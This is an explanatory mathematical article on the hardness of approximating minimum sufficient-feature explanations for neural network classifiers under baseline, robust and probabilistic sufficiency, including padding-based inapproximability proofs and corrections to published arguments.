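# Inapproximability of minimum explanation size for neural network classifiers

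## Sufficient feature sets and what it means to approximate the smallest one

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, the features of an input, and returns a class. One way to explain a single decision is to name a sufficient subset of the features, meaning that as long as those features keep their values, the class stays the same whatever values the others take. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that lets a machine reject papers. An author who asks for a reason might learn that the paper had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that these two facts guaranteed rejection regardless of its other features. The complete list of the paper's features would also be sufficient but would explain nothing, which is why people want the smallest sufficient set.

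For neural networks, the smallest set is very hard to find. For networks in general, there is also little hope of an algorithm that finds a set not much larger than the smallest. Stating this precisely requires some definitions, starting with what "enough to fix the decision" means.

### Three versions of sufficiency

Let f be a classifier on n features, x the input whose class is to be explained, and S a set of features. Let (x_S; z) be the input that agrees with x on S and with another input z on the rest. S is a sufficient set if f gives (x_S; z) the same class as x. This leaves open which z to consider, and the choice changes the problem a good deal. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, sort existing methods into three groups by which z they consider.

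Robust sufficiency allows no exceptions. It requires

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z in R,

where R is a region of permitted inputs. R can be the whole input domain. For images and other real-valued data it is more often a ball around x: Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, take all z with ‖z − x‖_p ≤ ε, which for p = ∞ lets each free feature move by at most ε. A claim of robust sufficiency means little until one knows R, since a set that holds the decision at ε = 0.01 may lose it at ε = 0.1.

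Probabilistic sufficiency asks only that the decision survive often enough. Given a distribution D over inputs and a threshold δ, it requires

Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ] ≥ δ, with z drawn from D.

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) call such a set δ-relevant and treat every feature as an independent fair coin flip. Some authors write the threshold as 1 − δ. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) write that the weaker requirement is usually adopted because sets that must withstand every possible change can be too large to be informative.

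Baseline sufficiency considers a single replacement b:

f(x_S; b) = f(x).

For handwritten digits, b might be an all-black image, and for a language model it might be the mask token that replaced hidden words during training. Checking whether a set passes takes one run of the network, but the result can change with the choice of b.

When R is the whole domain, a robustly sufficient set is also sufficient in the baseline sense for any b in the domain and in the probabilistic sense for any D, so the smallest robust set is at least as large as the smallest baseline or probabilistic one. This may not hold when R is a small ball, because b and most inputs drawn from D may lie outside it.

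### Minimum sets and irreducible sets

Consider three binary features and the classifier

f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3)

at the input (1,1,1), where f is 1. Let R contain all eight binary inputs. Fixing x1 = 1 makes f equal to 1 whatever the other two features do, so {1} is robustly sufficient. Fixing x2 = x3 = 1 does the same, so {2,3} is robustly sufficient as well. Neither {2} nor {3} is enough alone, and neither is the empty set. So {2,3} is irreducible: it is sufficient, and no proper subset of it is. The set {1} is irreducible too, but it is also the minimum set, the one with the fewest features of all sufficient sets. Bassan, Huang and Katz use this same function to show that a minimum set is always irreducible while an irreducible set need not be a minimum. Papers in the field call irreducible sets "subset-minimal" and minimum sets "cardinally minimal". Logicians know the robust kind of sufficient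 set as an implicant, and the irreducible robust kind as a prime implicant.

The difference matters because most tools with guarantees return irreducible sets. The standard procedure, as Refaeli and colleagues describe it, starts from the full input and tries the features one by one, dropping a feature whenever a verifier (a program that proves whether a decision holds throughout a region) confirms that the remaining ones still suffice. In the example, a run that tries x1 first can drop it, since {2,3} suffices, but can then drop nothing more. A run that starts with x2 or x3 ends at {1}. The order of deletion alone doubles the size of the explanation here, and on larger classifiers the ratio can be far larger.

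The procedure relies on the fact that adding a feature to a robustly sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fewer completions remain to check. The other two versions of sufficiency lack this property in general, so a failed deletion does not prove that every subset of the reduced set fails too. For example, g = (NOT x1) OR x2 outputs 1 at the input (1,1). If features are drawn as fair coin flips, g is 1 with probability 3/4 when nothing is fixed, but with probability 1/2 when x1 is fixed to 1. At a threshold of 0.7, the empty set is therefore sufficient and {1} is not. The same happens with the baseline (0,0), since g(0,0) = 1 but g(1,0) = 0.

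For f, the version of sufficiency also changes which sets are smallest. Under coin flips, f is 1 with probability 5/8 when no features are fixed, so at a threshold of 0.6 the minimum set is empty. At 0.7 each single feature suffices, including x2, which is not sufficient on its own in the robust sense. With baseline (0,0,0) the sufficient sets are the same as the robust ones, but with baseline (0,1,0) the set {3} also becomes sufficient, because the baseline already sets x2 = 1.

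### The approximation factor

An algorithm has approximation factor ρ(n) if, for every classifier on n features and every input, it returns a sufficient set at most ρ(n) times as large as the smallest one. This is a worst-case bound, so an algorithm that finds the minimum on nearly every network but returns 900 features instead of 3 on one of them has a factor of at least 300 for that n.

The full set of n input features is always sufficient. If the minimum sufficient set has at least one feature, the full set is at most n times as large as the minimum. An algorithm can therefore achieve an approximation factor of n by returning every feature without examining the network, so a useful guarantee must have a factor smaller than n.

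Returning the full input approximates the smallest sufficient set within a factor of n, and the negative theorems typically exclude a factor of n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for probabilistic sufficiency. For n = 10,000, the excluded factor is about 3,980 with ε = 0.1 and about 9,120 with ε = 0.01, compared with 10,000 for the full input. Strictly, these theorems concern growth as n increases, not any single n. They also leave open factors such as n/log n, which grow more slowly than n but faster than every n^(1−ε), though a factor that large would not guarantee a short explanation. A theorem that excluded only n^(1/2−ε) would be much weaker, since it would leave open an algorithm with factor √n, which is 100 when n = 10,000.

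The case of an empty minimum set needs separate handling. If f returns the same class throughout R, the empty set suffices, and any finite multiple of zero is zero, so an algorithm with any finite approximation factor would have to return the empty set. In the robust version this is already hard, because it amounts to recognising formulas that are true under every setting of their variables. An impossibility result obtained this way is easy to prove but has little to do with the sizes of explanations, so the informative theorems are those whose hard cases have a minimum of one or more.

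### Complexity classes and gap reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, meaning one that runs in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some setting of the variables makes a Boolean formula true; a setting that does so is the proof. coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have such a proof. An example is whether a formula is true under every setting, since a single setting that makes the formula false proves that the answer is no.

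Σ2P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains problems of the form "is there an x such that a condition holds for every y?" An NP-style search could solve them if it had an oracle that answered NP questions in one step. NP^PP problems also begin with a choice of x, but then involve counting the values of y that meet the condition. In the model problem, E-MAJ-SAT, the task is to decide whether some setting of the first k variables leaves a formula true for more than half of the settings of the rest. Here the oracle answers majority questions, which make up the class PP. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it.

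All hardness results of this kind are conditional, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe the classes are different. If P equalled NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, and the Σ2P-hard problems in it would also be solvable in polynomial time.

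Hardness of finding the exact minimum does not by itself rule out good approximations. A proof by Bassan, Eliav and Gur for baseline sufficiency shows why. They start from a formula φ on n variables and ask whether it is satisfiable. If setting every variable to 1 makes φ true, the answer is yes and there is nothing left to do. Otherwise they take the classifier

f = φ OR (x1 AND x2 AND … AND xn),

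the input of all ones, and the baseline of all zeros. Keeping a set S then produces the setting with ones exactly on S. If S is the full set, the second half of f is true. For any smaller S the second half is false, so f is 1 only if φ is true at that setting. A sufficient set with at most n − 1 features therefore exists exactly when φ is satisfiable, and an efficient algorithm for the exact minimum would solve satisfiability.

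But the two cases may differ by a single feature, n − 1 versus n. Once n exceeds 100, an algorithm that may return a set one per cent too large need not distinguish them, so the proof does not rule out near-perfect approximation.

A gap reduction rules this out by making the minimum sizes in the two cases very different. Suppose an efficient translation turns formulas into networks on 10,000 features, where the smallest sufficient set has at most 10 features if the formula is satisfiable and more than 5,000 if it is not. An algorithm with approximation factor 100 must then return at most 1,000 features for a satisfiable formula and more than 5,000 for an unsatisfiable one, so the size of its answer shows whether the formula is satisfiable. An efficient algorithm that achieved this factor on networks of every size such a translation produces would therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial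 time, which would imply that P equals NP.

In general, if the minimum is at most a in yes-cases and above b in no-cases, the reduction rules out approximation within any factor ρ up to b/a. This includes programs that only estimate the minimum without producing a set, because a number between the minimum and ρ times the minimum is enough to distinguish yes-cases from no-cases. Proofs often create the gap by padding, which replaces single variables with many copies. The copies increase n, and the theorem expresses the excluded factor in terms of n, so a construction that needs many more features to create the same gap yields a weaker theorem.

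### From Boolean circuits to networks

The proof about φ treats a formula as if it were a neural network. This is legitimate because a network can compute any Boolean circuit, and Barceló and colleagues give an explicit recipe. The building block is the ReLU unit, which forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise: relu(t) = max(0, t). On inputs that are 0 or 1:

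- NOT x is relu(1 − x).
- x1 AND … AND xm is relu(x1 + … + xm − (m − 1)), which reaches 1 only if all m inputs are 1.
- x1 OR … OR xm is NOT of the AND of the negated inputs, which simplifies to relu(1 − relu(1 − x1 − … − xm)).

In a layered network, each unit takes input only from the layer just before it, so identity units, relu(x), carry a value forward when a later layer uses it. At the output, a step unit computes 2x − 1 and returns 1 if the result is at least 0. The step is a fair model of a trained classifier because only the sign of the final score determines the class.

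For f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), the recipe gives a network whose first layer computes h1 = relu(x1) and h2 = relu(x2 + x3 − 1). The next two layers compute h3 = relu(1 − h1 − h2) and h4 = relu(1 − h3), and the output is the step function applied to 2h4 − 1. At (1,1,1), h1 and h2 are both 1, so h3 is 0, h4 is 1, and the class is 1. At (0,1,0), h1 and h2 are both 0, so h3 is 1, h4 is 0, and the class is 0.

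The translation takes polynomial time and makes variable i of the circuit feature i of the network, so the two have exactly the same sufficient sets on binary inputs. Any approximation factor ruled out for circuits is therefore also ruled out for networks. Barceló and colleagues observe that their hardness results already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

For robust sufficiency, Bassan, Eliav and Gur extend the hardness result from binary inputs to the real-valued inputs that networks take in practice. For each feature they add units that compute | |x_i − 1/2| − 1/2 |, which is 0 when x_i is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere else. They then wire the output so that any positive value pushes the network towards the class of the original input. Fractional values therefore don't help to change the decision, so checking sufficiency reduces to the original problem of searching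 binary completions. The construction works for an unrestricted domain, and for a ball around x big enough to contain every binary input.

An inapproximability theorem applies to algorithms that guarantee an approximation factor on all networks, including networks built from formulas, which nobody trains as classifiers. The theorem leaves open the possibility that the networks people train are easier, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur say that such limits do not directly determine how long a heuristic runs in practice.

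### How hard the exact problem is

Complexity theorists state the exact problem as a yes-or-no question: given f, x and a number k, is there a sufficient set with at most k features? Finding the minimum set is at least as hard as answering this question, since comparing the minimum's size with k gives the answer. The three versions of sufficiency put the problem in three different complexity classes because they differ in what checking a candidate set requires.

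With a baseline, checking whether a subset is sufficient takes one run of the network. The only hard part is choosing among the 2^n subsets, which makes the problem NP-complete.

In the robust version, Barceló and colleagues prove that checking whether a set is sufficient is coNP-complete. A completion that changes the class is a short proof that the set fails, but in general there is no known short proof that a set is sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the same check as an NP-complete verification query, which is consistent if the query asks whether such a completion exists. The check stays in coNP for real-valued inputs, because a proof of failure can list which ReLU units are active, and linear programming then finds suitable values for the features. Finding a small set that is sufficient under every completion is a Σ2P problem. Barceló and colleagues show that it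 is complete for that class on binary inputs, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur extend the result to discrete and continuous domains.

Because the problem is Σ2P-complete, no polynomial number of verification queries would find the minimum set on every network unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, even if each query took no time. Refaeli and colleagues say the required number is exponential, which is a somewhat stronger claim than follows from the standard assumption, although trying all subsets does take exponentially many queries. They also show that the problem stays Σ2P-hard when the network is a sum of separate parts that each read only a constant number of features.

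Checking probabilistic sufficiency requires counting the completions that preserve the classification, rather than searching for one that changes it. For Boolean circuits whose features are set by fair coin flips, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sufficient set of at most a given size exists is NP^PP-complete when the threshold is at least 1/2 but below 1. They exclude a threshold of exactly 1 because checking a set is then in coNP. Bassan, Eliav and Gur derive NP^PP-hardness for neural networks by encoding circuits as networks. Much of the difficulty of counting comes from sets whose probability is almost exactly at the threshold. Sampling works well for the other sets, but choosing among subsets remains hard.

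| Version of sufficiency | Checking one given set | Is there a set of at most k features? | Why the classes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one run of the network | NP-complete | only the choice of the set is hard |
| Robust | coNP-complete | Σ2P-complete | after the choice, every completion must keep the class |
| Probabilistic | PP-hard | NP^PP-hard | after the choice, one must weigh the completions that keep the class against those that do not |

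## Hardness when the other features take one fixed replacement value

With a single baseline b, checking whether a set is sufficient takes one run of the network. Only the network's behavior on inputs that take each feature's value from x or b matters. If the size of the smallest sufficient set were easy to approximate in any setting, one would expect it to be easy in this one.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) states that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to approximate the smallest baseline sufficient set of a ReLU network within a factor of n^(1−ε). The statement is true, but the paper's proof does not establish it. It can be proved with a small change to another construction in the paper.

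Their appendix also restates the theorem with a weaker factor, n^(1/2−ε), for all three versions of sufficiency. The lemmas that follow state n^(1/2−ε) only for the robust version, where the construction multiplies the number of features, and n^(1−ε) for the other two. The 1/2 in the baseline case is probably a mistake, so the n^(1−ε) claim is the one to test.

### The reduction from Max-Clique

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph where every two are joined by an edge, and Max-Clique is the problem of finding a largest one. Bassan, Eliav and Gur start from Håstad's 1999 theorem that approximating Max-Clique within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard on graphs with n vertices, for any ε > 0.

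They give each vertex one binary feature and write the formula

ψ = AND of (NOT x_u OR NOT x_v), over all pairs u, v not joined by an edge.

The formula ψ is true exactly when the vertices set to 1 form a clique. A network f computes ψ, the input to be explained is all zeros, and the baseline is all ones. The input has class 1, because every clause holds when all variables are 0. Keeping a set S at 0 switches every vertex outside S to 1, so S is sufficient exactly when the vertices outside S form a clique. A smallest sufficient set therefore consists of all vertices outside a largest clique.

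For example, a graph might have four vertices a, b, c and d, with a, b and c all joined to one another and d joined only to c. The pairs without an edge are a–d and b–d, so ψ = (NOT a OR NOT d) AND (NOT b OR NOT d). The largest clique is {a, b, c}, and the smallest sufficient set is {d}. If d is held at 0, ψ stays true even when the other three all switch to 1.

The argument so far is correct, and it gives a second proof that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. It doesn't show that approximating the minimum is hard, because a large difference in clique size can become a small difference in the size of the smallest sufficient set. If the largest clique in a graph on n vertices has ω vertices, the smallest sufficient set has n − ω features. Consider two graphs on 10,000 vertices, one with a largest clique of 100 and the other with a largest clique of 2. The clique sizes differ by a factor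 of 50, but the smallest sufficient sets have 9,900 and 9,998 features, a difference of about one per cent. An algorithm with an approximation factor of 2 could return all 10,000 features for both graphs, and nothing about the cliques could be inferred from its answers. The same is true for any graph whose largest clique contains at most half the vertices.

When the largest clique is bigger than that, returning every feature is no longer within a factor of 2 of the minimum, but a simple algorithm still is. The complement graph joins the pairs of vertices that the original graph does not. The sufficient sets here are its vertex covers, meaning the sets that contain at least one end of every edge. The textbook algorithm for vertex cover goes through these edges one at a time and adds both ends to S whenever neither is already in it. At the end, S contains at least one end of every edge, so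 it is sufficient. The pairs that the algorithm added have no vertices in common, and any sufficient set must contain at least one vertex from each, so S is at most twice the minimum size. On the four-vertex example, the algorithm adds a and d and returns two features, although one is enough.

The algorithm does not need the graph as input, because it can find the edges by running the network on each pair of vertices. Two vertices lack an edge exactly when f outputs 0 with those two features set to 1 and all the others set to 0. The number of runs is polynomial in the number of vertices, and for 10,000 vertices it is about 50 million.

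An efficient algorithm can therefore approximate the minimum explanation size within a factor of 2 on every network that the reduction produces. If approximating it within a factor of n^(1−ε) were NP-hard on these networks, P would equal NP. A more careful analysis of the construction can't establish the stronger result, since the construction can't transfer hardness beyond a factor of 2. Bassan, Eliav and Gur call the reduction approximation-preserving, but it preserves only the optimal solutions. The third version of their paper, dated 2 March 2025, still uses the clique argument without repairing it.

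### A direct proof by padding

Their proof that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which uses f = φ OR (x1 AND … AND xn), is more useful. Its gap can be as small as one feature because φ and the long AND use the same variables. If the AND has its own variables, the gap can be made arbitrarily large. The following derivation is not from the paper.

Let φ be a formula on n variables u1, …, un, written as an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of variables and negated variables. If φ is true when every variable is 0, it is satisfiable and there is nothing left to decide, so assume φ(0) = 0. Add m new variables v1, …, vm and define

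f(u, v) = φ(u) OR (v1 AND v2 AND … AND vm).

The network now has N = n + m features. Let the input be all ones and the baseline all zeros. The input has class 1, because every v is 1. Keeping a set S leaves the features in S at 1 and sends all the others to 0, so S is sufficient exactly when at least one of these holds:

- S contains every v.
- Setting the u-features in S to 1, and the other u-features to 0, makes φ true.

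If φ is satisfiable, the u-features that are 1 in any satisfying assignment form a sufficient set of at most n features. If φ is unsatisfiable, every sufficient set must contain all the v-features, and these suffice, so the minimum is m. The assumption φ(0) = 0 means that the empty set is never sufficient, so the result doesn't depend on the case where the minimum is zero.

With n = 10 and m = 1,000, the network has 1,010 features. The smallest sufficient set has at most 10 features if φ is satisfiable and exactly 1,000 if it is not. An algorithm with an approximation factor of 50 would therefore tell the two cases apart, and in the first it would even produce a solution. A sufficient set with fewer than 1,000 features must leave out some v, so its u-features must make φ true. (A formula on 10 variables is of course no challenge, since one can try all 1,024 settings. The numbers only illustrate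 the gap.)

To get the full factor, let m = n^c for a fixed whole number c. The ratio between the two cases is then at least

m/n = n^(c−1).

The number of features is N = n + n^c, which is at most 2n^c, so the factor to be excluded satisfies

N^(1−ε) ≤ 2 · n^(c−cε).

The ratio exceeds this factor whenever n^(cε−1) > 2. If c > 1/ε, the exponent cε − 1 is positive, so the inequality holds for all sufficiently large n. For example, with ε = 0.1 and c = 20, it holds for n ≥ 3. Since c is fixed, the network has polynomial size, so a polynomial-time algorithm with approximation factor N^(1−ε) would decide satisfiability in polynomial time. This proves the theorem as Bassan, Eliav and Gur state it.

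Padding with m = n^c rules out approximation factors up to roughly N^(1−1/c). The example above has c = 3, and its ratio of 100 is about N^0.67. With c = 11, the exponent rises to about 0.91.

The networks can also be very shallow. For each clause of φ, one ReLU unit computes relu(1 − t), where t is the number of true literals in the clause (its variables and negated variables). The unit outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. One more unit computes w = relu(v1 + … + vm − (m − 1)), which is 1 only if every v is 1. If φ has k clauses, let the final score be

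k·w − (number of failed clauses),

with class 1 when the score is at least 0. If w = 1, the score cannot be negative. If w = 0, it is at least 0 only when no clause fails. So the theorem already holds for networks with a single hidden layer, and the padding costs one hidden unit however large m is. It holds for real-valued inputs too, without further work, because every mixture of this input and this baseline consists of zeros and ones.

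### What the gap means at ordinary sizes

For a network of a given size, a larger gap leaves room only for a smaller formula. A network with 10,000 features can embed a formula on 100 variables with a ratio of 99, or one on 1,000 variables with a ratio of 9. A ratio near 10,000^0.9, about 3,980, leaves room for only two variables, and a formula that small is easy to solve by hand. The theorem therefore does not imply that every 10,000-feature network is too hard for an algorithm with a factor of 3,000.

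Ruling out a constant approximation factor takes much less padding. For a factor of 100, m = 101n is enough, so there are only about a hundred times as many features as variables.

A factor of n is easy to achieve. One run on the baseline shows whether the empty set is sufficient, and if it is not, the full input is at most n times as large as the minimum. Testing every set of at most k features and returning the smallest one that works improves this factor, but takes roughly n^k runs. If none works, the minimum is at least k + 1, so the full input is within a factor of n/(k + 1). For n = 1,000 and k = 2, this takes 500,501 runs and gives a factor of about 333. The method is efficient for any fixed k, but the factor still grows in proportion to n, as expected from the theorem.

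The choice of baseline can also reduce n. If x and b have the same value for a feature, keeping or replacing it makes no difference, so no minimum set contains it. Only the features on which x and b differ count towards n. Bassan, Eliav and Gur replace masked pixels in images of handwritten digits with black, and the borders of these images are already black. If 150 of an image's 784 pixels are not black, those 150 pixels are always sufficient, and the trivial factor is at most 150. In the hard cases, the input and the baseline differ on every feature, so n is not reduced.

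### Irreducible sets under a baseline

Even finding an irreducible set can be NP-hard here. Deleting features one by one finds such a set in the robust version, but can fail in this one. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove the hardness with the same unpadded function, φ OR (x1 AND … AND xn), where φ is false at all ones. The full set is irreducible exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, so any irreducible set an algorithm returns shows whether φ is satisfiable.

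For the padded function, by contrast, the set of all v-features is always sufficient. It is also always irreducible, because once any v is missing, only φ could keep the class at 1, and φ(0) = 0. Finding an irreducible set is therefore trivial, but finding one anywhere near the minimum size is NP-hard. An irreducible set of 1,000 features could be the smallest possible or a hundred times too large, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish these cases on all of these networks unless P equals NP.

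Deleting features one at a time can also leave far more features than necessary, even when the formula is easy to satisfy. Let φ = u1 AND NOT u2, with 1,000 v-features. The set {u1} is sufficient, because it gives u1 = 1 and u2 = 0. Suppose the procedure starts from the full input and tries the v-features first. While u1 and u2 are both still 1, φ is false, so dropping any v-feature changes the class and all 1,000 must stay. The procedure can then delete both u1 and u2, so it ends with 1,000 features when one would have been enough.

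### The claim of "no bounded approximation"

Bassan, Huang and Katz claim that, unless P equals NP, the smallest sufficient set for a single input has "no bounded approximation", even when the dataset that supplies the replacement values has only one point. This sounds stronger than hardness of approximation within a factor of n^(1−ε). By contrast, they prove approximation guarantees for explanations averaged over a whole dataset.

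The formal setting is the probabilistic one, with the distribution D concentrated on the dataset. But the hard case has an all-ones input and a dataset containing only the all-zeros point. This point differs from the input on every feature, so for any non-empty S the definition conditions on an event that never happens, and the probability is undefined. The proofs avoid this by taking the features in S from the input and the others from the data point, which is baseline sufficiency with the data point as the baseline. Each set then has probability 0 or 1, so every threshold above 0 gives the same problem.

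Read literally, the claim cannot be right. The full input is always sufficient, so an algorithm can check the empty set and, if that is not sufficient, return all n features. The minimum is then at least 1, so the approximation factor is at most n. The proof in the appendix overlooks the fact that a sufficient set always exists. It uses a bounded approximation to decide whether one exists, and cites an earlier lemma for the hardness of that question. The lemma shows only that it is hard to tell whether any set smaller than the full input is sufficient. This separates a minimum size of n from one of at most n − 1, a gap too small to rule out any constant approximation factor above 1.

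The claim holds if "bounded" means bounded by a constant that does not depend on n. Padding proves this version and the stronger one with n^(1−ε). It also covers the tree ensembles in the paper's theorem, such as random forests. As the paper notes, a random forest can represent any AND of clauses with only polynomial growth in size. The padded function has this form because it is the AND of the clauses (c_i OR v_j), over every clause c_i of φ and every v_j. If every v_j is 1, all these clauses hold. If some v_j is 0, the clauses containing it hold only if every c_i holds, which means φ is true.

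Bassan, Huang and Katz make the same claim for contrastive sets, which are sets of features whose replacement changes the class, and here it is literally true. Let f compute φ, let the input be all ones, and assume φ is false there. Let the baseline be all zeros, so that replacing a set of features turns them to 0 and leaves the rest at 1. Some replacement changes the class exactly when φ is satisfiable, so deciding whether any contrastive set exists is NP-hard. An algorithm that returned a contrastive set of any size whenever one exists would therefore solve satisfiability. Even replacing every feature might leave the class unchanged, so no set is guaranteed to be contrastive in the way that the full input is guaranteed to be a sufficient explanation.

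This hardness comes from the question of existence and has nothing to do with size. In many applications existence is not in doubt, because the baseline was chosen to have a different class from the input, and then replacing every feature is certain to work. The padding argument covers this case as well, with a small change made here. Take

g(u, v) = φ(u) OR (every v is 0),

with the same input and baseline, and again assume that φ is false at all ones. The input has class 0 and the baseline has class 1. Changing the class requires either replacing every v or replacing u-features so that φ becomes true. The smallest contrastive set therefore has at most n features if φ is satisfiable and exactly m if it is not. This is the same gap as before, so a factor of N^(1−ε) is NP-hard for contrastive sets even when replacing all the features is known to change the class.

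## Hardness when most changes to the other features must leave the decision intact

A few very unlikely completions can force a robustly sufficient set to be large. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example with 1,000 binary features. The classifier outputs 1 when a weighted sum is at least 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000, and every other feature has weight 1. At the input of all ones, a robustly sufficient set needs the first feature and 250 others, because all the remaining features could be 0. If the free features are instead set independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability, about half of them are 1, and fixing the first feature alone preserves the decision with probability above 0.999999.

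Pr(S) is the probability that the class stays the same when the features in S keep their values and independent fair coins set the others. A set S is sufficient at threshold δ if Pr(S) ≥ δ. This weaker requirement allows much smaller sets, but it doesn't make them easier to find. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) proved the main results in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, the journal version of their 2019 preprint. They extended the NP^PP-completeness of the exact problem to every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, where the preprint covered only thresholds of 1/2 and above. They also studied whether accepting an approximate answer makes the problem easier.

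### A tolerance on the probability and a tolerance on the size

Counting is hard mainly for sets whose probability is almost exactly at the threshold, and few users would care whether Pr(S) is 0.9 or 0.8999999. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduce a tolerance γ. A test must accept S if Pr(S) ≥ δ and reject it if Pr(S) < δ − γ. Between those values, either answer is allowed.

Sampling is enough for such a test. Draw

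N = ⌈2 ln(3)/γ²⌉

random completions, run the classifier on each, and accept S if the share that keeps the class is at least δ − γ/2. A wrong answer requires the observed share to miss the true probability by more than γ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its mean, limits the chance of this to exp(−Nγ²/2), which is at most 1/3. For γ = 0.1 the test needs 220 samples, and for γ = 0.01 it needs 21,973. With γ = 0.1, raising the number to 2,764 brings the chance of error below one in a million. None of these figures depends on how many features the classifier has.

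The tolerance moves the problem from NP^PP to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3.

The second relaxation concerns the choice among subsets, which sampling does not make easier. It lets an algorithm return a set larger than the minimum, by up to an approximation factor ρ. Under both relaxations, the algorithm must find a set with Pr(S) ≥ δ − γ that has at most ρ times as many features as the smallest set with Pr(S) ≥ δ. This comparison favors the algorithm, because its set has to meet a lower threshold than the set it is compared with.

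Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the problem is still hard to approximate. For every δ between 0 and 1, every γ from 0 up to but not including δ, and every α > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of n^(1−α) on all classifiers with n features unless P equals NP. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm that achieved this factor with high probability would decide satisfiability in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which most complexity theorists also think impossible.

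### The reduction from satisfiability

When omitted features are all set to 0, plain padding already gives a factor of this kind. That argument fails when fair coin flips set the omitted features, because each one is 0 only half the time. If the only satisfying assignment of the formula φ sets ten variables to 0, omitting those ten gives them all the right values with probability 2^(−10).

The remedy is to replace each variable of φ by an AND of q copies:

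U_i = u_i1 AND u_i2 AND … AND u_iq.

Fixing all the copies at 1 makes U_i equal to 1. Leaving them all free makes U_i equal to 0 unless every coin comes up 1, which happens with probability 2^(−q). The choice between fixing and freeing a group of copies therefore works almost like a choice between 1 and 0. The classifier is

f = φ(U_1, …, U_d) OR (v_1 AND v_2 AND … AND v_(m+p)),

and the input to be explained is all ones, which has class 1 because every v is 1. The proof sets

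q = ⌈log2(d/(1 − δ))⌉ and p = ⌊log2(1/(δ − γ))⌋ + 1,

and leaves m open for now.

Suppose φ has a satisfying setting, and fix all the copies of each variable that is 1 in it. This uses at most dq features. Each remaining group should come out as 0 and fails to do so with probability 2^(−q). There are at most d such groups, so the probability that at least one fails is at most d · 2^(−q), which is at most 1 − δ by the choice of q. The fixed features are therefore sufficient at threshold δ.

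If φ is unsatisfiable, its half of f is false whatever values the copies take, so the decision stays the same only when every v is 1. Fixing at most m features leaves at least p of the v-features free, and the probability that these are all 1 is at most 2^(−p). This is less than δ − γ, so no set of at most m features reaches even the lower threshold.

Take a formula with d = 20 variables, δ = 0.9 and δ − γ = 0.1. Then d/(1 − δ) is 200, so q = 8, and the small set has at most 160 features. The error is at most 20/256, or about 0.08. A value of p = 4 is enough for the other case, since 2^(−4) = 0.0625. One lemma in the preprint by Wäldchen and colleagues rounds up instead of down and gives p = 5, which also works. With m = 25,600, the classifier has 25,764 features. Either some set of at most 160 features preserves the decision with probability 0.9, or no set of up to 25,600 features preserves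 it with probability 0.1. An algorithm with an approximation factor of 100 would return at most 16,000 features in the first case and more than 25,600 in the second, so its output would show whether φ is satisfiable.

As with a baseline, one can assume that φ is false when every variable is 0. The empty set then preserves the class with probability at most about 0.08 in this example, so the minimum explanation size is never zero.

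Making the thresholds more extreme increases q and p only logarithmically. For δ = 0.999999 and δ − γ = 0.000001, the same formula gives q = 25 and p = 20. Then either 500 features preserve the decision in all but one completion in a million, or no set of m features preserves it in even one in a million. In the worst case, a user therefore gains nothing by accepting a far less reliable explanation than the one they asked for.

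To get the full factor of n^(1−α), Wäldchen and colleagues use a larger m, which grows roughly as (2dq)^(1/α) and is polynomial in d for any fixed α. For the 20-variable formula with δ = 0.9, their m is 102,401 when α = 0.5 and about 10^25 when α = 0.1. At the size of a real classifier, the construction gives a more modest ratio, such as the 160 in the example, which is about the square root of the number of features. Plain padding with a baseline would reach about 1,290 with the same formula and number of features, so the copies reduce the ratio by a factor of eight.

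### Which networks and which distributions

The hard classifiers can be written as neural networks with only one more hidden layer than in the baseline case, which computes the ANDs of copies. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a fixed number of layers and bounded weights suffice, so general limits on depth or weight size would not remove the hard cases. They think restrictions tied to training data are more promising, but too poorly understood to support a theorem. They also stress in the preprint that this is a worst-case result, and the same group has proposed a heuristic for networks.

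In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur extend the theorem to ReLU networks with the factor n^(1−ε). They describe the original as a result about classifiers written as an AND of clauses, although Wäldchen and colleagues state it for Boolean circuits. The difference matters little, because f can be written as an AND of clauses if each clause of φ has at most three literals. Replacing the variables by ANDs of copies then turns each clause into at most q³ clauses, or 512 for q = 8, and these can be combined with the v-features as in the baseline case.

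The theorem covers free features set by independent fair coin flips, but the construction also works with biased flips. For example, if each free feature independently keeps its value with probability 0.9, then 51 copies per variable and p = 22 give the same two thresholds as before, and the small set grows from 160 features to 1,020.

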